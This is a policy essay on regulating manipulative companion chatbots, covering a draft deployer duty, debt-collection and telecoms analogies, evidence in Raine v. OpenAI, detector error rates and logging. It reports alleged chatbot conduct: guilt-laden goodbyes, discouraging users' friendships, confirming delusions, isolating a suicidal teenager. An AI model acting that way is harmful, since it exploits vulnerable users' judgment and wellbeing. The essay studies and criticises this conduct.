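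OpenAI first moved Florida's case to federal court, arguing that the case raised questions of federal law (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). In private suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT isn't legally a product.

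No court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive. If Florida wins, the court will also have to decide what counts as one violation, since the state can claim up to $10,000 for each. For a user with Nadia's history, the maximum could be $10,000 if the court counted each user as one violation, or $310,000 if it counted each of the 31 goodbyes that the chatbot answered with a reason to stay.

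## What would a pattern-based duty on deployers say?

A pattern-based duty would have to specify which conduct counts, how often it must happen before a regulator can step in, and what the deployer must then do. The draft below is only an illustration that combines parts of existing laws, and its numbers are placeholders.

1. A deployer must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and stop courses of manipulative conduct by its chatbot.
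2. The conduct that counts is delaying or obstructing a user who wants to end a conversation, take a break or close an account; discouraging a user's relationships with other people; using guilt or threats of loss to influence a user; and reinforcing a false belief that could lead a user into harm.
3. A regulator may presume a course of conduct towards one user if such conduct occurs on ten or more days in any six weeks. It may presume one across the product if such conduct recurs among users more often than isolated errors would explain. The deployer may rebut either presumption, and the regulator may prove a course of conduct below these levels.
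4. Acts belong to one course of conduct if they push users towards the same result or come from the same feature of the product.
5. A course of conduct breaches the duty only if a reasonable person would think it likely to bypass or exploit users' judgment and to leave them worse off in more than a trivial way. That person knows whatever the deployer knew or would have learned from reasonable checks. Nobody has to prove that harm occurred.
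6. Conduct does not count if it serves a genuine therapeutic or safety purpose, or if it belongs to a fiction that the user asked for and can leave at any time.
7. Once a deployer learns of a likely pattern, whether from a user's objection, outside research or its own tests, it must investigate promptly and correct what it finds.

Most of the list in clause 2 has a counterpart in Washington's new law on companion chatbots, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026). The law lists eight manipulative techniques, including encouraging minors to keep things from their parents and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship. It sets no repetition threshold, so operators must take reasonable measures against even a single use. That makes sense for children, but an adult might welcome some of the techniques, such as being prompted to come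 back for companionship. The draft therefore has a shorter list and requires repetition.

The draft includes false beliefs, which are not on Washington's list, because some of the worst recorded cases involve delusions that a chatbot confirmed for weeks. This item is the hardest to apply because a regulator would have to decide what is false. It is limited to beliefs that could lead to harm, so it would not cover horoscopes or religion, but it would cover a chatbot that keeps agreeing that a man's neighbours are poisoning him.

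The safety exception in clause 6 is necessary because the listed conduct is sometimes right. If a user says goodbye just after mentioning an overdose, a chatbot should try to keep them talking, and it may reasonably discourage someone from going back to a violent partner. The therapeutic exception needs tighter limits, because otherwise any companion app could claim it by calling itself therapy. A deployer should have to show why the treatment requires the conduct. That would be hard to show for messages that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, since the wellness app Flourish didn't use them.

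### One user or the whole product

Clause 3 has two thresholds because a pattern can occur with one user without occurring across many, and vice versa. A chatbot may reinforce one man's fear of his neighbours for five weeks because of what he keeps typing, while tests on new accounts find nothing wrong. Or it may send one guilt-inducing goodbye to each of a million people who try the app for one evening and never return.

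British telecoms law already lets a regulator act on a pattern spread across many people. Section 128 of the Communications Act 2003 applies to anyone who persistently misuses a phone network in a way likely to cause unnecessary annoyance, inconvenience or anxiety. Misuse is persistent if it happens often enough to show "a pattern of behaviour or practice", even if each occasion affected a different person.

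Ofcom's *Persistent Misuse* (2016) explains how the communications regulator uses this power. Its top priority at the time was silent calls, in which the person who answers hears nothing. These often happen when a call centre's software dials more people than its staff can talk to. Ofcom treats a silent call as misuse if its cause was within the caller's control, even if nobody at the call centre chose to frighten the person who answered. Ofcom usually examines six to 12 weeks of calls and looks for more silent calls than human error or one-off technical faults could explain.

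Ofcom can do this without proving injury to a named person because its main aim is to stop the practice. It only needs to know what silent calls are likely to do to people. A chatbot regulator could work the same way. De Freitas and colleagues could show that clinging replies kept people chatting longer on average, but not which people would have stayed anyway. A court would need to know whether Nadia would have stayed anyway to decide whether to compensate her, but a regulator could decide whether the company should change its replies without knowing that.

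An order to change the product based on averages also affects users who liked it as it was. Averages can also miss rare but severe cases, like that of the man who fears his neighbours. The duty must therefore also cover single-user patterns, even though this requires the deployer to notice what is happening in one person's conversations.

### How Regulation F made harassment countable

American debt-collection law shows how a regulator can turn a vague ban on harassment into something companies can count. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 prohibits collectors from phoning people "repeatedly or continuously" with intent to annoy, abuse or harass them, but doesn't say how many calls are too many. Courts disagreed widely on the meaning. One judge thought 11 calls in six weeks could show intent to harass, while another dismissed a claim over 149 calls in two months for lack of evidence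 of an unacceptable pattern.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) describes both cases in *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)* (2020), which explains the rule it wrote in response. Between 2011 and 2018, the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission received more than 100,000 complaints about repeated collection calls. Since November 2021, a collector who calls someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within a week of speaking to them about it, is presumed to have broken the law. A collector who stays within both limits is presumed to have complied. The rule was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Debt Collection Practices (Regulation F)*.

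The CFPB first proposed a fixed limit of seven calls a week. Consumer groups objected that a collector could then make all seven in a few minutes, and collectors that they might be unable to warn someone about an imminent foreclosure. The CFPB kept the number but made it a presumption that evidence can rebut in either direction. Seven calls in one day may now be harassment even though they stay within the weekly limit, and so may a call to someone who has asked the collector to stop. An eighth call may be lawful if it warns of a late fee due the next day.

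The CFPB described its choice of seven calls a week as a reasonable policy judgment, and did not base it on research showing when calls become harmful. Consumer groups had asked for three calls a week and collectors for as many as 15. In an earlier survey, 74% of people whom collectors contacted one to three times a week thought this was too often. A chatbot regulator would have even less evidence for a threshold of ten days in six weeks. It could still choose a number to tell companies when to start checking, as long as it did not treat nine days as safe.

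Ofcom's experience is a warning about numerical thresholds. Its earlier *Statement of policy on the persistent misuse of an electronic communications network* treated an abandoned-call rate of up to three per cent as a mitigating factor. An abandoned call is one where the person who answers hears a recorded message because no member of staff is free. *Ofcom removes 3% 'safe harbour' for abandoned calls* (2016), from the DMA, a marketing trade body, reports that Ofcom dropped the threshold because it had created confusion. Companies have less certainty under the replacement, but they can no longer treat three per cent as an allowance to use up.

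Under Regulation F, acts that are lawful on their own can also amount to harassment together. The official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* describes a collector who makes seven unanswered calls in a week and also sends several unsolicited emails. Even if neither the calls nor the emails alone would break the law, their cumulative effect is probably harassment. Regulators therefore already apply course-of-conduct reasoning to companies.

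The CFPB also had to address intent, which the 1977 Act requires. In its commentary, the CFPB assumes that collectors intend the natural consequences of what they do. It was concerned that a more specific test would let collectors escape liability by denying afterwards that they had meant to harass anyone. The test in the draft duty is what a reasonable person with the company's information would expect. This avoids the problem of proving intent and also covers replies that emerged from training without anyone choosing them.

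### What is the chatbot equivalent of a call?

Chatbot messages are harder to count usefully than a debt collector's phone calls. Most people don't want the calls, but users want most of the messages, so somebody has to decide which ones are manipulative. The draft's threshold therefore creates a presumption only that there was a course of conduct, not that the company broke the law. A regulator could count manipulative messages in several ways.

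| What to count | Advantage | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | Needs no judgment about content | Send fewer, longer messages |
| Notifications the user did not ask for | The company starts the contact and has an exact record | Put the same appeals inside the chat |
| Manipulative replies to a goodbye | The user has clearly said they want to leave | Make the appeal before the user says goodbye |
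| Days with any listed conduct | Covers all four kinds of conduct | Concentrate the conduct on fewer days |

Companies can already count notifications. The Decoder reported that Meta was testing chatbots that would contact users first, but would send only one follow-up message, and only to users who had sent at least five messages in the previous 14 days.

Goodbyes are also fairly easy to find. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 common expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl", but found a goodbye in only 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. Counting replies to goodbyes would therefore cover many of the heaviest users but miss most of the times people leave. The draft counts days instead, which also prevents one long argument from meeting the threshold on its own. A regulator could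 still prove a course of conduct within a single night.

*Evaluating Regulation F* (Ron-El and Kuehnhoff, 2022) offers some evidence of how companies respond to a limit on one kind of contact. It reports a survey of 117 consumer advocates about six months after the rule took effect. The advocates thought most collectors were keeping to the call limits, though this was hard to check. But of the 48 who gave a substantive answer about text messages, 27 had seen more of them since the rule began. Most of those who answered also said that collectors generally ignored requests to stop using a particular channel.

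The rise in texts may not be gaming, because the rule expressly allows texts without a numerical limit. The advocates also mostly see people who are having trouble with debt collectors. Still, a chatbot company that had to limit clinging replies could easily move them into notifications or emails, so the count should cover every channel. It should also combine all of a user's characters, so that someone with four AI companions does not get four times as many guilt trips. Regulation F instead counts calls separately for each debt, so one collector could call a person with four debts 28 times a week without exceeding the limit.

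It would be harder to stop companies from changing the wording. If a regulator looked mainly for appeals to guilt, a company that selects replies for session length might end up using more hints that the chatbot has something else to say, the tactic that kept people longest in the experiments. Clause 2 therefore covers any reply that delays a user's exit, whatever emotion it appeals to. A company could also program its chatbot to stop after nine days of listed conduct. The regulator could still bring a case, but nine evenings of clinging goodbyes would be better for the user than thirty-one.

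### Nadia's six weeks under the draft

Most of the six messages from Nadia's companion chatbot would count. The remark that evenings with her are the best part of the day is ordinary warmth. But the notification about being forgotten uses guilt, and the request for ten more minutes delays a break. The comments about the birthday dinner, people who have never been lonely, and her tiredness after seeing friends discourage her from spending time with other people, although the dinner comment could also be read as kind.

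The goodbyes easily reach the threshold. Some of the chatbot's thirty-one reasons to keep chatting may have been innocent, such as a film recommendation she had asked for earlier. Even if a reviewer excluded ten evenings for that reason, twenty-one would remain, more than twice the number needed.

The regulator would still have to show that the pattern was likely to leave her worse off in more than a trivial way. If each reply delayed her for as long as in the experiments, all thirty-one would have delayed her by a total of 13 to 42 minutes over six weeks. Most people would call that trivial. The three comments about her friends could have done more damage, but they are harder to count, and three is far below the threshold.

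Clause 4 lets the regulator combine the comments with the goodbyes, since both encourage her to spend more time in the app. The company's records may also show that she stayed in on Saturday after the message about her tiredness. The company could use the rest of the chat history in its defense. If the chatbot had regularly encouraged her to see other people, the case should fail. If the chatbot had almost never done so, the regulator could reasonably order the company to change its replies and notifications. A fine would be harder to justify unless the company already knew about the pattern and left it in place.

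The case for a product-wide order might be stronger. The same replies would also reach people lonelier than Nadia, or people trying to get to sleep before an early shift. The regulator could test the app's replies without using Nadia's chat history.

### A role-play that should not count

Suppose Marta, 41, has to tell her father she won't be moving back in with him. She asks the same app to play him, guilt trips included, so that she can practise saying no. On twelve evenings in three weeks, the chatbot, speaking as her father, begs her not to leave him on his own and complains that her friends have turned her against him. Software that counted only listed conduct might rate her conversations as more manipulative than Nadia's.

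The duty should not cover this scene. Knox and colleagues list rehearsing difficult conversations among the possible benefits of AI companions. Marta asked for the scene and knows what it is for, and the pleading is what she needs to practise resisting. When she types that she is going to bed, the chatbot drops the role and says goodnight. If it kept pleading in her father's voice, it would no longer be helping her rehearse, and that reply should count towards a pattern.

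Companies might describe everything as fiction. The company behind Nadia's app could say that Theo is a fictional boyfriend and that she chose him. Regulation F has a useful rule for a similar problem. A call does not count towards the limit if the person agreed to it, but they must give that agreement directly to the collector, and it lasts only seven days (Code of Federal Regulations, 2025). Likewise, a user's request for manipulative fiction should be specific and should expire. Choosing "affectionate" from a menu on the first evening would not justify six weeks of guilt-tripping.

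Washington's law instead exempts video game chatbots that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as mental health. That exemption is easier to apply, but it would not help Marta, who uses a general companion app.

Some users will choose a jealous lover and enjoy hearing it beg them to stay. Under the draft, the character could beg as much as these users liked within the story, but the app would have to let them go once they made clear that they really wanted to leave. That might spoil the illusion for some of them, but they would lose much less than they would under a ban on jealous characters.

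### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

The draft places the main duty on the deployer, and Washington's law similarly covers whoever makes the chatbot available or controls access to it. Under Ofcom's policy, a company can be liable for calls made by a call centre it hires. Ofcom does not usually pursue the phone network that carried the calls, but it may if the network was involved in the misuse, for example by helping a caller fake a number.

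A model developer has more influence than a phone network, though, because its model generates the words. If the model flatters people because of its training, a three-person companion company cannot retrain it. The company can give the model firmer instructions, filter its replies or rent a different model. But a small deployer may not discover a fault until its users have been exposed to it for weeks.

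Developers should therefore have a narrower duty to tell deployers what their tests show about manipulation, pass on warnings and correct faults that recur across products. Comparing products would help a regulator find the cause of manipulation. If five unrelated apps use the same model and all five make users feel guilty for leaving, the model is the likely cause. If only one does, the regulator should look first at the instructions that company gave the model. A company that both trains a model and offers it to the public would have both duties.

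The deployer should also be responsible for characters that users write and share on its service, because it can test and remove them. Placing the same duty on a teenager who wrote a clingy character as a hobby would be excessive.

### Criminal, civil or regulatory enforcement

The debate over coercive control involves a similar choice between prosecution and private lawsuits. *Coercive Control Legislation* (Garrett, 2023), a student article in the *California Law Review*, argues for letting survivors sue their abusers rather than making coercive control a crime. After an arrest, prosecutors decide what happens next, whatever the survivor wants. Police may also arrest the survivor by mistake, and domestic-violence prosecutions fall disproportionately on people of colour. Garrett also doubts that the offence deters abusers, noting that only 16% of 7,034 arrests under the British law up to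 July 2018 led to charges.

California's family courts can already issue restraining orders for coercive control. The state defines it as a pattern that "in purpose or effect" unreasonably interferes with a person's free will and liberty, so a survivor does not have to prove intent. Garrett wants survivors to be able to claim damages as well.

Some of these arguments do not apply to companies, since Nadia is unlikely to be arrested by mistake for something her chatbot did. The argument about choice does apply, because Nadia may not want prosecutors to read three thousand private messages aloud in court, and a private claim would leave that decision to her. But Garrett accepts that most survivors cannot afford a lawyer and that lawyers may refuse to work for a share of uncertain damages. Nadia's losses would be smaller and harder to prove. American courts also apply a demanding test to claims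 for purely emotional harm. According to Knox and colleagues, the company must have knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm and behaved in a way that a civilised community would find intolerable.

A regulator can better deal with a fault that affects many people slightly. Under section 128, Ofcom must tell a company what it has found and normally allow at least a month for a reply, or seven days in an urgent case. It can then order the company to stop the misuse and put things right, and impose a penalty of up to £2 million. That procedure would work well when a company hadn't noticed what its chatbot was doing, although the penalty would need to be higher to deter a large company.

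A legislature could let users enforce the duty alongside the regulator. Washington treats a breach of its chatbot law as an unfair business practice, and users can also sue, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). Under the draft duty, private claims would work best for users who objected and were ignored, because the company's records would contain the objection. Criminal penalties could be limited to defying a regulator's final order, such as when a manager leaves guilt-inducing notifications on after being ordered to switch them off.

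## What evidence would prove a pattern?

Proving a pattern requires evidence of what the chatbot said, and evidence that its messages are linked, that the company knew or should have known about them, and that harm followed. A user suing for damages must prove she was harmed, but under the draft duty a regulator would only have to show that harm was likely.

| What to prove | Useful evidence | What the company may answer |
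|---|---|---|
| What was said | Full transcripts, notifications and emails, with times | Someone picked out the worst messages |
| The messages are linked | The model version, instructions and stored memories behind each message; similar replies to test accounts | The user steered the conversation |
| The company knew or should have known | Complaints, safety flags, internal messages, experiments comparing versions of the product | Nobody at the company had noticed, or could have |
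| Harm followed | Records of the user's life before and after; comparison with users of a changed version | It would have happened anyway |

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how plaintiffs and defendants might argue over such evidence. Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August for wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), alleges that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

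The Raines' case is still at an early stage. *Order Re* (2026), a California court order on a petition to coordinate lawsuits over ChatGPT, grouped the case with similar ones and noted the father's opposition. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Four more people sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the group behind those suits expects the suits to join the others. No known ruling decides whether the Raines' claims are true, and no trial date is known.

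### Counting messages and reading them

*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the Raines' complaint at length. The Raines rely on both counts and quotations. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They quote ChatGPT to argue that it isolated him. When it advised him not to leave his family a sign, it allegedly wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

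OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers. Both figures may be correct, since advice to talk to a trusted adult is not necessarily a warning against suicide.

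These counts don't mean much without the messages. A reply that offers a crisis line will often mention suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may come from the very replies that OpenAI cites in its defence. ChatGPT also tends to write longer messages than a teenager does, which could raise its count. Equally, a hundred referrals are weaker evidence for OpenAI if other replies undid them. Suppose a chatbot tells a boy on ten evenings to talk to his mother, and on the eleventh, when he is about to, advises him to wait. The count favours the company ten to one, but anyone reading the messages in order would worry most about the eleventh evening.

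Reading the full transcripts can also help the company. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) argues that the family quoted selected parts of the chats that "require more context". OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and later added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. If so, ChatGPT may not have started his isolation, but that would not justify discouraging him from reaching out again.

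Another family's case shows that a word count conveys little on its own. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the conversations convinced his son that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Software that searched for dangerous words would not flag either term, and a reviewer who saw only the count would not know why it mattered.

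A better method is to count responses to one kind of situation, as with Nadia's forty goodbyes. In Adam's case, reviewers could find every exchange in which he considered telling someone how he felt, and record whether ChatGPT encouraged him, discouraged him or changed the subject. They should write down the rule for choosing these exchanges before reading them, so that neither side can adjust it to get a better total.

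### Linking the messages

The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age and that he had called it his "primary lifeline". They also allege that he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March 2025. OpenAI's software flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. If these figures are right, the conversations were getting worse. But depression can deepen for other reasons, so the trend can't establish that ChatGPT was making it worse. The order of messages within each exchange would be better evidence, especially if ChatGPT suggested keeping secrets before Adam did.

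The company's technical records can also connect messages that look unrelated. Suppose the company behind Nadia's app changed its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to make Theo "more affectionate", and the clinging goodbyes began the next day. An investigator could replay her conversations up to each goodbye with the old and new instructions, repeating each replay many times because replies vary. If Theo gave her a reason to stay in 12% of the replays with the old instructions and 76% with the new ones, the change probably caused most of the clinging goodbyes. This test only works if the company has kept the old instructions.

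Written instructions are easier to interpret than a model's internal workings, but they can be ambiguous too. The Raines allege that OpenAI told ChatGPT to continue conversations about self-harm without changing the subject, but also not to encourage self-harm. An instruction like that could link hundreds of replies to one decision. It would not prove manipulation, because continuing to talk to someone in despair may be right.

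### What the company knew

OpenAI's software allegedly flagged 377 messages in Adam's account for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Yet the family says the software gave the last photograph he uploaded, on the day he died, a self-harm risk of 0%, despite months of earlier warnings. If that is true, the software scored the photograph without using the history OpenAI already had.

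The flags are better evidence of the danger Adam was in than of ChatGPT's conduct. They identified the subject of a message, so a conversation in which a chatbot persuades a boy to call his doctor might set off just as many. To prove that OpenAI should have known about isolating replies, the family would need to show that a reviewer would have found them in the flagged conversations.

Other plaintiffs also treat a flag as proof that the company knew of the danger. After a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims' families sued OpenAI for failing to report the shooter. They note that OpenAI had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says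 ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Under a "should have known" test, plaintiffs would only have to show that a reasonable company would have read the conversation after such a flag.

A warning is better evidence of what a company knew if it predates the harm. After the Raines sued, OpenAI said that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The statement came four months after Adam's death, so it doesn't prove what the company knew while he was alive. An internal message from January 2025 saying the same thing would be much more damaging. The family also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on isolated prompts. They infer this from what OpenAI published about a later model, GPT-5, so they would need the original test records to confirm it. If they are right, OpenAI could hardly defend itself by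 saying it didn't know what happened in long conversations, because it had barely tested them.

The family must also show that OpenAI could have acted. They allege that it already had software to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The comparison is limited because refusing to reproduce song lyrics is much simpler than deciding when to stop talking to a suicidal teenager.

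The most persuasive document for proving a product-wide pattern would connect a test result to a decision. If a product manager wrote, "Version B keeps people 40 seconds longer, a few say it's clingy, let's go with B", a regulator would need little else to prove knowledge. If the company chose between versions automatically, there may be no such message, and the regulator would have to rely on complaints and on what proper testing would have revealed.

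### Why most alarms may be false

What a company should have known also depends on what it could have found. Its staff can't read a million people's conversations, so it would need software to pick out likely patterns. The software's sensitivity is the share of real patterns it finds, and its specificity is the share of unaffected users it does not flag.

Suppose that 0.5% of a million users experience a real pattern, and that a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. These figures are invented, and the detector is probably better than a company could build today.

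| | Real pattern | No pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 985,050 | 985,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,450 alarms, or 31%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of unaffected users, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber correct ones. The share of correct alarms falls as the pattern gets rarer. OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, according to The Irish Times' *A teenager started by asking AI for help with his homework* (2025). If manipulative patterns were equally rare, only 12% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

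A civil claim usually has to be more likely true than not, so an alarm that is right 31% of the time can't prove one on its own. Reviewers can still use it to decide which histories to read. At 20 minutes each, the 14,450 flagged histories would take about 4,800 hours, or less than three years' work for one person. A company with a million users can afford that, though the review would still miss 500 real cases that the alarm didn't flag.

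Waiting for several flags before acting would remove many false alarms. Suppose another detector checks each session separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, meaning that one false flag doesn't make another more likely, an unaffected user has a 26% chance of getting at least one flag over 30 sessions (1 − 0.99³⁰), but only a 0.33% chance of getting three or more. Among the 995,000 unaffected users, about 259,000 would have at least one flag and about 3,300 would have three or more.

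The stricter rule would still catch most real patterns. If a chatbot manipulates someone in ten sessions and the detector has only a 60% chance of catching each one, it will flag at least three of them about 99% of the time. A detector that is fairly poor at identifying single incidents can therefore be good at identifying patterns, as long as its errors are independent.

A detector's errors are often not independent from one session to the next. Marta, who rehearses arguments with a chatbot playing her father, has the same kind of conversation every evening, so a detector that mistakes the first one for manipulation will probably flag the rest too. Other users may always joke about death or write in a dialect that the software handles badly. In the extreme case, the detector flags every session of 1% of unaffected users and no sessions of the others. Its error rate is still 1% per session,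 but 9,950 people now have three or more false flags, three times as many as if the errors were independent. Further flags against the same user then add no evidence of manipulation beyond the first.

Missed cases can also cluster in one user's history. If a chatbot manipulates someone through hints every night, a detector that doesn't classify hints as manipulation will miss them every time. Companies should therefore test a detector on the complete histories of people whose data wasn't used to train it, and report its errors per user as well as per message.

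### How well people and models recognise manipulation

All these calculations assume that someone can tell which conversations are manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues scripted the manipulation in their experiment, so they could check human coders' judgments against the script, which isn't possible with real conversations. The coders' judgments showed "substantial but imperfect" agreement with the script, though some of the disagreement may have arisen because the chatbot didn't follow it properly.

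The people chatting did much worse than the coders. They flagged only 4% of the sycophantic turns but followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. They flagged 14% of the turns where the chatbot implied it had human feelings or experiences, and followed 73% of those recommendations. If a company trained its detector on users' reports, the detector would learn to miss sycophancy, which influenced people at least as much as anything else in the study.

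Existing detectors also mostly classify one message at a time. The detector Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose from nine openly available models classifies single turns. They also describe SHIELD, a detector its makers tested on invented one-turn conversations. Moore and colleagues had long chat histories but still labelled individual messages. No known study has measured how reliably people or models can judge whether weeks of real conversation amount to manipulation. A regulator would need such a study before treating a detector's output as more than a reason to investigate.

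Raw agreement between reviewers can overstate their reliability. If two reviewers each labelled a random 1% of messages as manipulative, they would agree about 98% of the time, because both would nearly always answer no. The useful figure is how much more often they agree than they would by chance. Reviewers also need to read the histories without knowing what happened to the user, since a warm message can look sinister to someone who knows its recipient later died. Including the histories of contented users would show whether reviewers can distinguish them from those of users who were harmed.

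### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

OpenAI's main answer to the Raines is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It told the court that a full reading of the chats shows this, and that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including by arguing that Adam broke its terms of use.

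A history of suicidal thoughts makes other explanations of Adam's death more plausible. It doesn't exclude ChatGPT as a cause, because a person who is already ill can be made worse. If Adam told ChatGPT about that history, OpenAI's own records contained a warning that he was especially vulnerable. Messages that support OpenAI's argument on causation could then also be evidence that the company knew he was at risk.

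Courts must also decide causation separately for each person harmed. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Their estates sued in different courts. In April 2026, a federal judge let the case brought by Soelberg's estate continue, reasoning that whether GPT-4o caused his death was a different question from whether it caused hers, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

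Comparing heavy users with light users cannot show whether heavy use makes people lonely, since some people may chat so much because they were already lonely. Researchers can adjust for how lonely or depressed people were at the start, but not for differences they did not measure.

Removing the clinging goodbyes for a random half of users would give a fairer comparison. Suppose the company behind Nadia's app tries this with 200,000 new users. Six months later, 4% of users with the clinging goodbyes have lost touch with most of their friends, compared with 3.2% of users without them. Chance could easily produce that gap between two groups of 500, but not between two groups of 100,000. The clinging goodbyes would then have isolated about 800 people.

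If a company hasn't run an experiment, researchers could compare users just before and after it changed the product. OpenAI, for example, once withdrew an update after ChatGPT began excessively validating users' harmful or delusional statements. But other things, such as the school term, change over the same weeks, and some people stop using a product when it changes. A gradual release gives better evidence because researchers can compare users who have the new version with similar users who don't have it yet. No known published study has used such a change in a commercial chatbot to measure harm.

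Even a good experiment may not be enough to prove Nadia's own case. In the invented experiment, 4,000 people who got the old replies lost touch with their friends, but about 3,200 of them would have done so anyway, so the chance that the replies caused any one of them to lose touch is about 20%. The replies would have to more than double the risk for the experiment alone to show that they were the likely cause. Otherwise, Nadia would need evidence about herself, such as a text to Priya cancelling their Saturday plans a few minutes after Theo reminded her how tired she had been.

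## What would companies have to log, and what would that cost in privacy?

To enforce the draft duty, a regulator would need records of what the chatbot wrote, when it wrote it, which settings it was using, and how the company responded to warnings. The settings reveal little about users, so a company could keep them for years. Nearly all the privacy risk comes from the conversations, which may contain things a user has told nobody else. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations after about three months unless there is a complaint or warning, although some users would lose evidence before they realised they needed it.

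### A minimum record

No known law requires a chatbot company to keep everything in this table, which is an illustration like the draft duty itself.

| Field | What it helps to prove | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Account code instead of a name | Repeated conduct towards one user | Forty goodbyes from one person look like one goodbye from each of forty people |
| Messages, or a summary of them | Listed conduct, or a fiction the user asked for | Nobody can check what the chatbot wrote |
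| Time of each message | The number of days and the order of events | The regulator can't apply the ten-day threshold |
| Model version | A common cause | Nobody can tell whether a new model changed the replies |
| System prompt | A common cause, and what the company chose | Nobody can replay a conversation with the old instructions |
| Stored memories at the time | A link between something the user confided and a later message | A targeted remark looks like a coincidence |
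| Safety flags | What the company knew or should have known | The company can more easily plead ignorance |
| Notifications and emails | Contact that the company started | The messages hardest to excuse are missing |
| Experiment group | The effect of a design choice | Nobody can compare users with and without it |
| Action after a warning | Whether the company investigated and corrected the fault | A company that ignored a complaint looks like one that acted on it |

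Logging the model version and system prompt would reveal almost nothing about users. The company behind Nadia's app can store each version of its prompt once and label every message with a version number. But it rents its model from a developer, and if the developer withdraws that model, nobody can replay her conversations with it. The developer would therefore have to keep old versions available to investigators for a time.

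Stored memories are more sensitive than their length suggests. The note "Gets tired after seeing people" summarizes weeks of what Nadia said in confidence. To limit copying, the company could log each change to the memory and the date of the change, instead of saving the whole memory with every message.

Companies could log summaries instead of the text of the messages. For one of Nadia's goodbyes, software might record only "23:14, user says goodnight, reply gives a reason to stay". If that line leaked, it would embarrass her much less than the full conversation would. But the software will make mistakes, and nobody can correct them without the text. If the regulator later decides to count hints as well as appeals to guilt, it can't recount from summaries that left hints out. The company would also be writing the only evidence against itself. It should therefore keep the text for a short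 time and the summaries for longer.

### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers (in the Act's narrower sense) to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

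Most companion chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, whose high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. A companion that infers emotions from a user's voice might qualify, because the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data. Theo would not qualify, because it only reads what Nadia types. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logs of events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but does not expressly require the text of conversations.

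Laws on companion chatbots require less. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow when users express suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain personal information. A regulator could not learn from them how a chatbot responds when users say goodbye, or what happened to any one user.

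Data-protection law, however, limits such logging. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and needs a special justification to handle data about health, sex life, religion or politics. Conversations with an AI companion may well cover all four. Users can often demand deletion, but a company may refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim.

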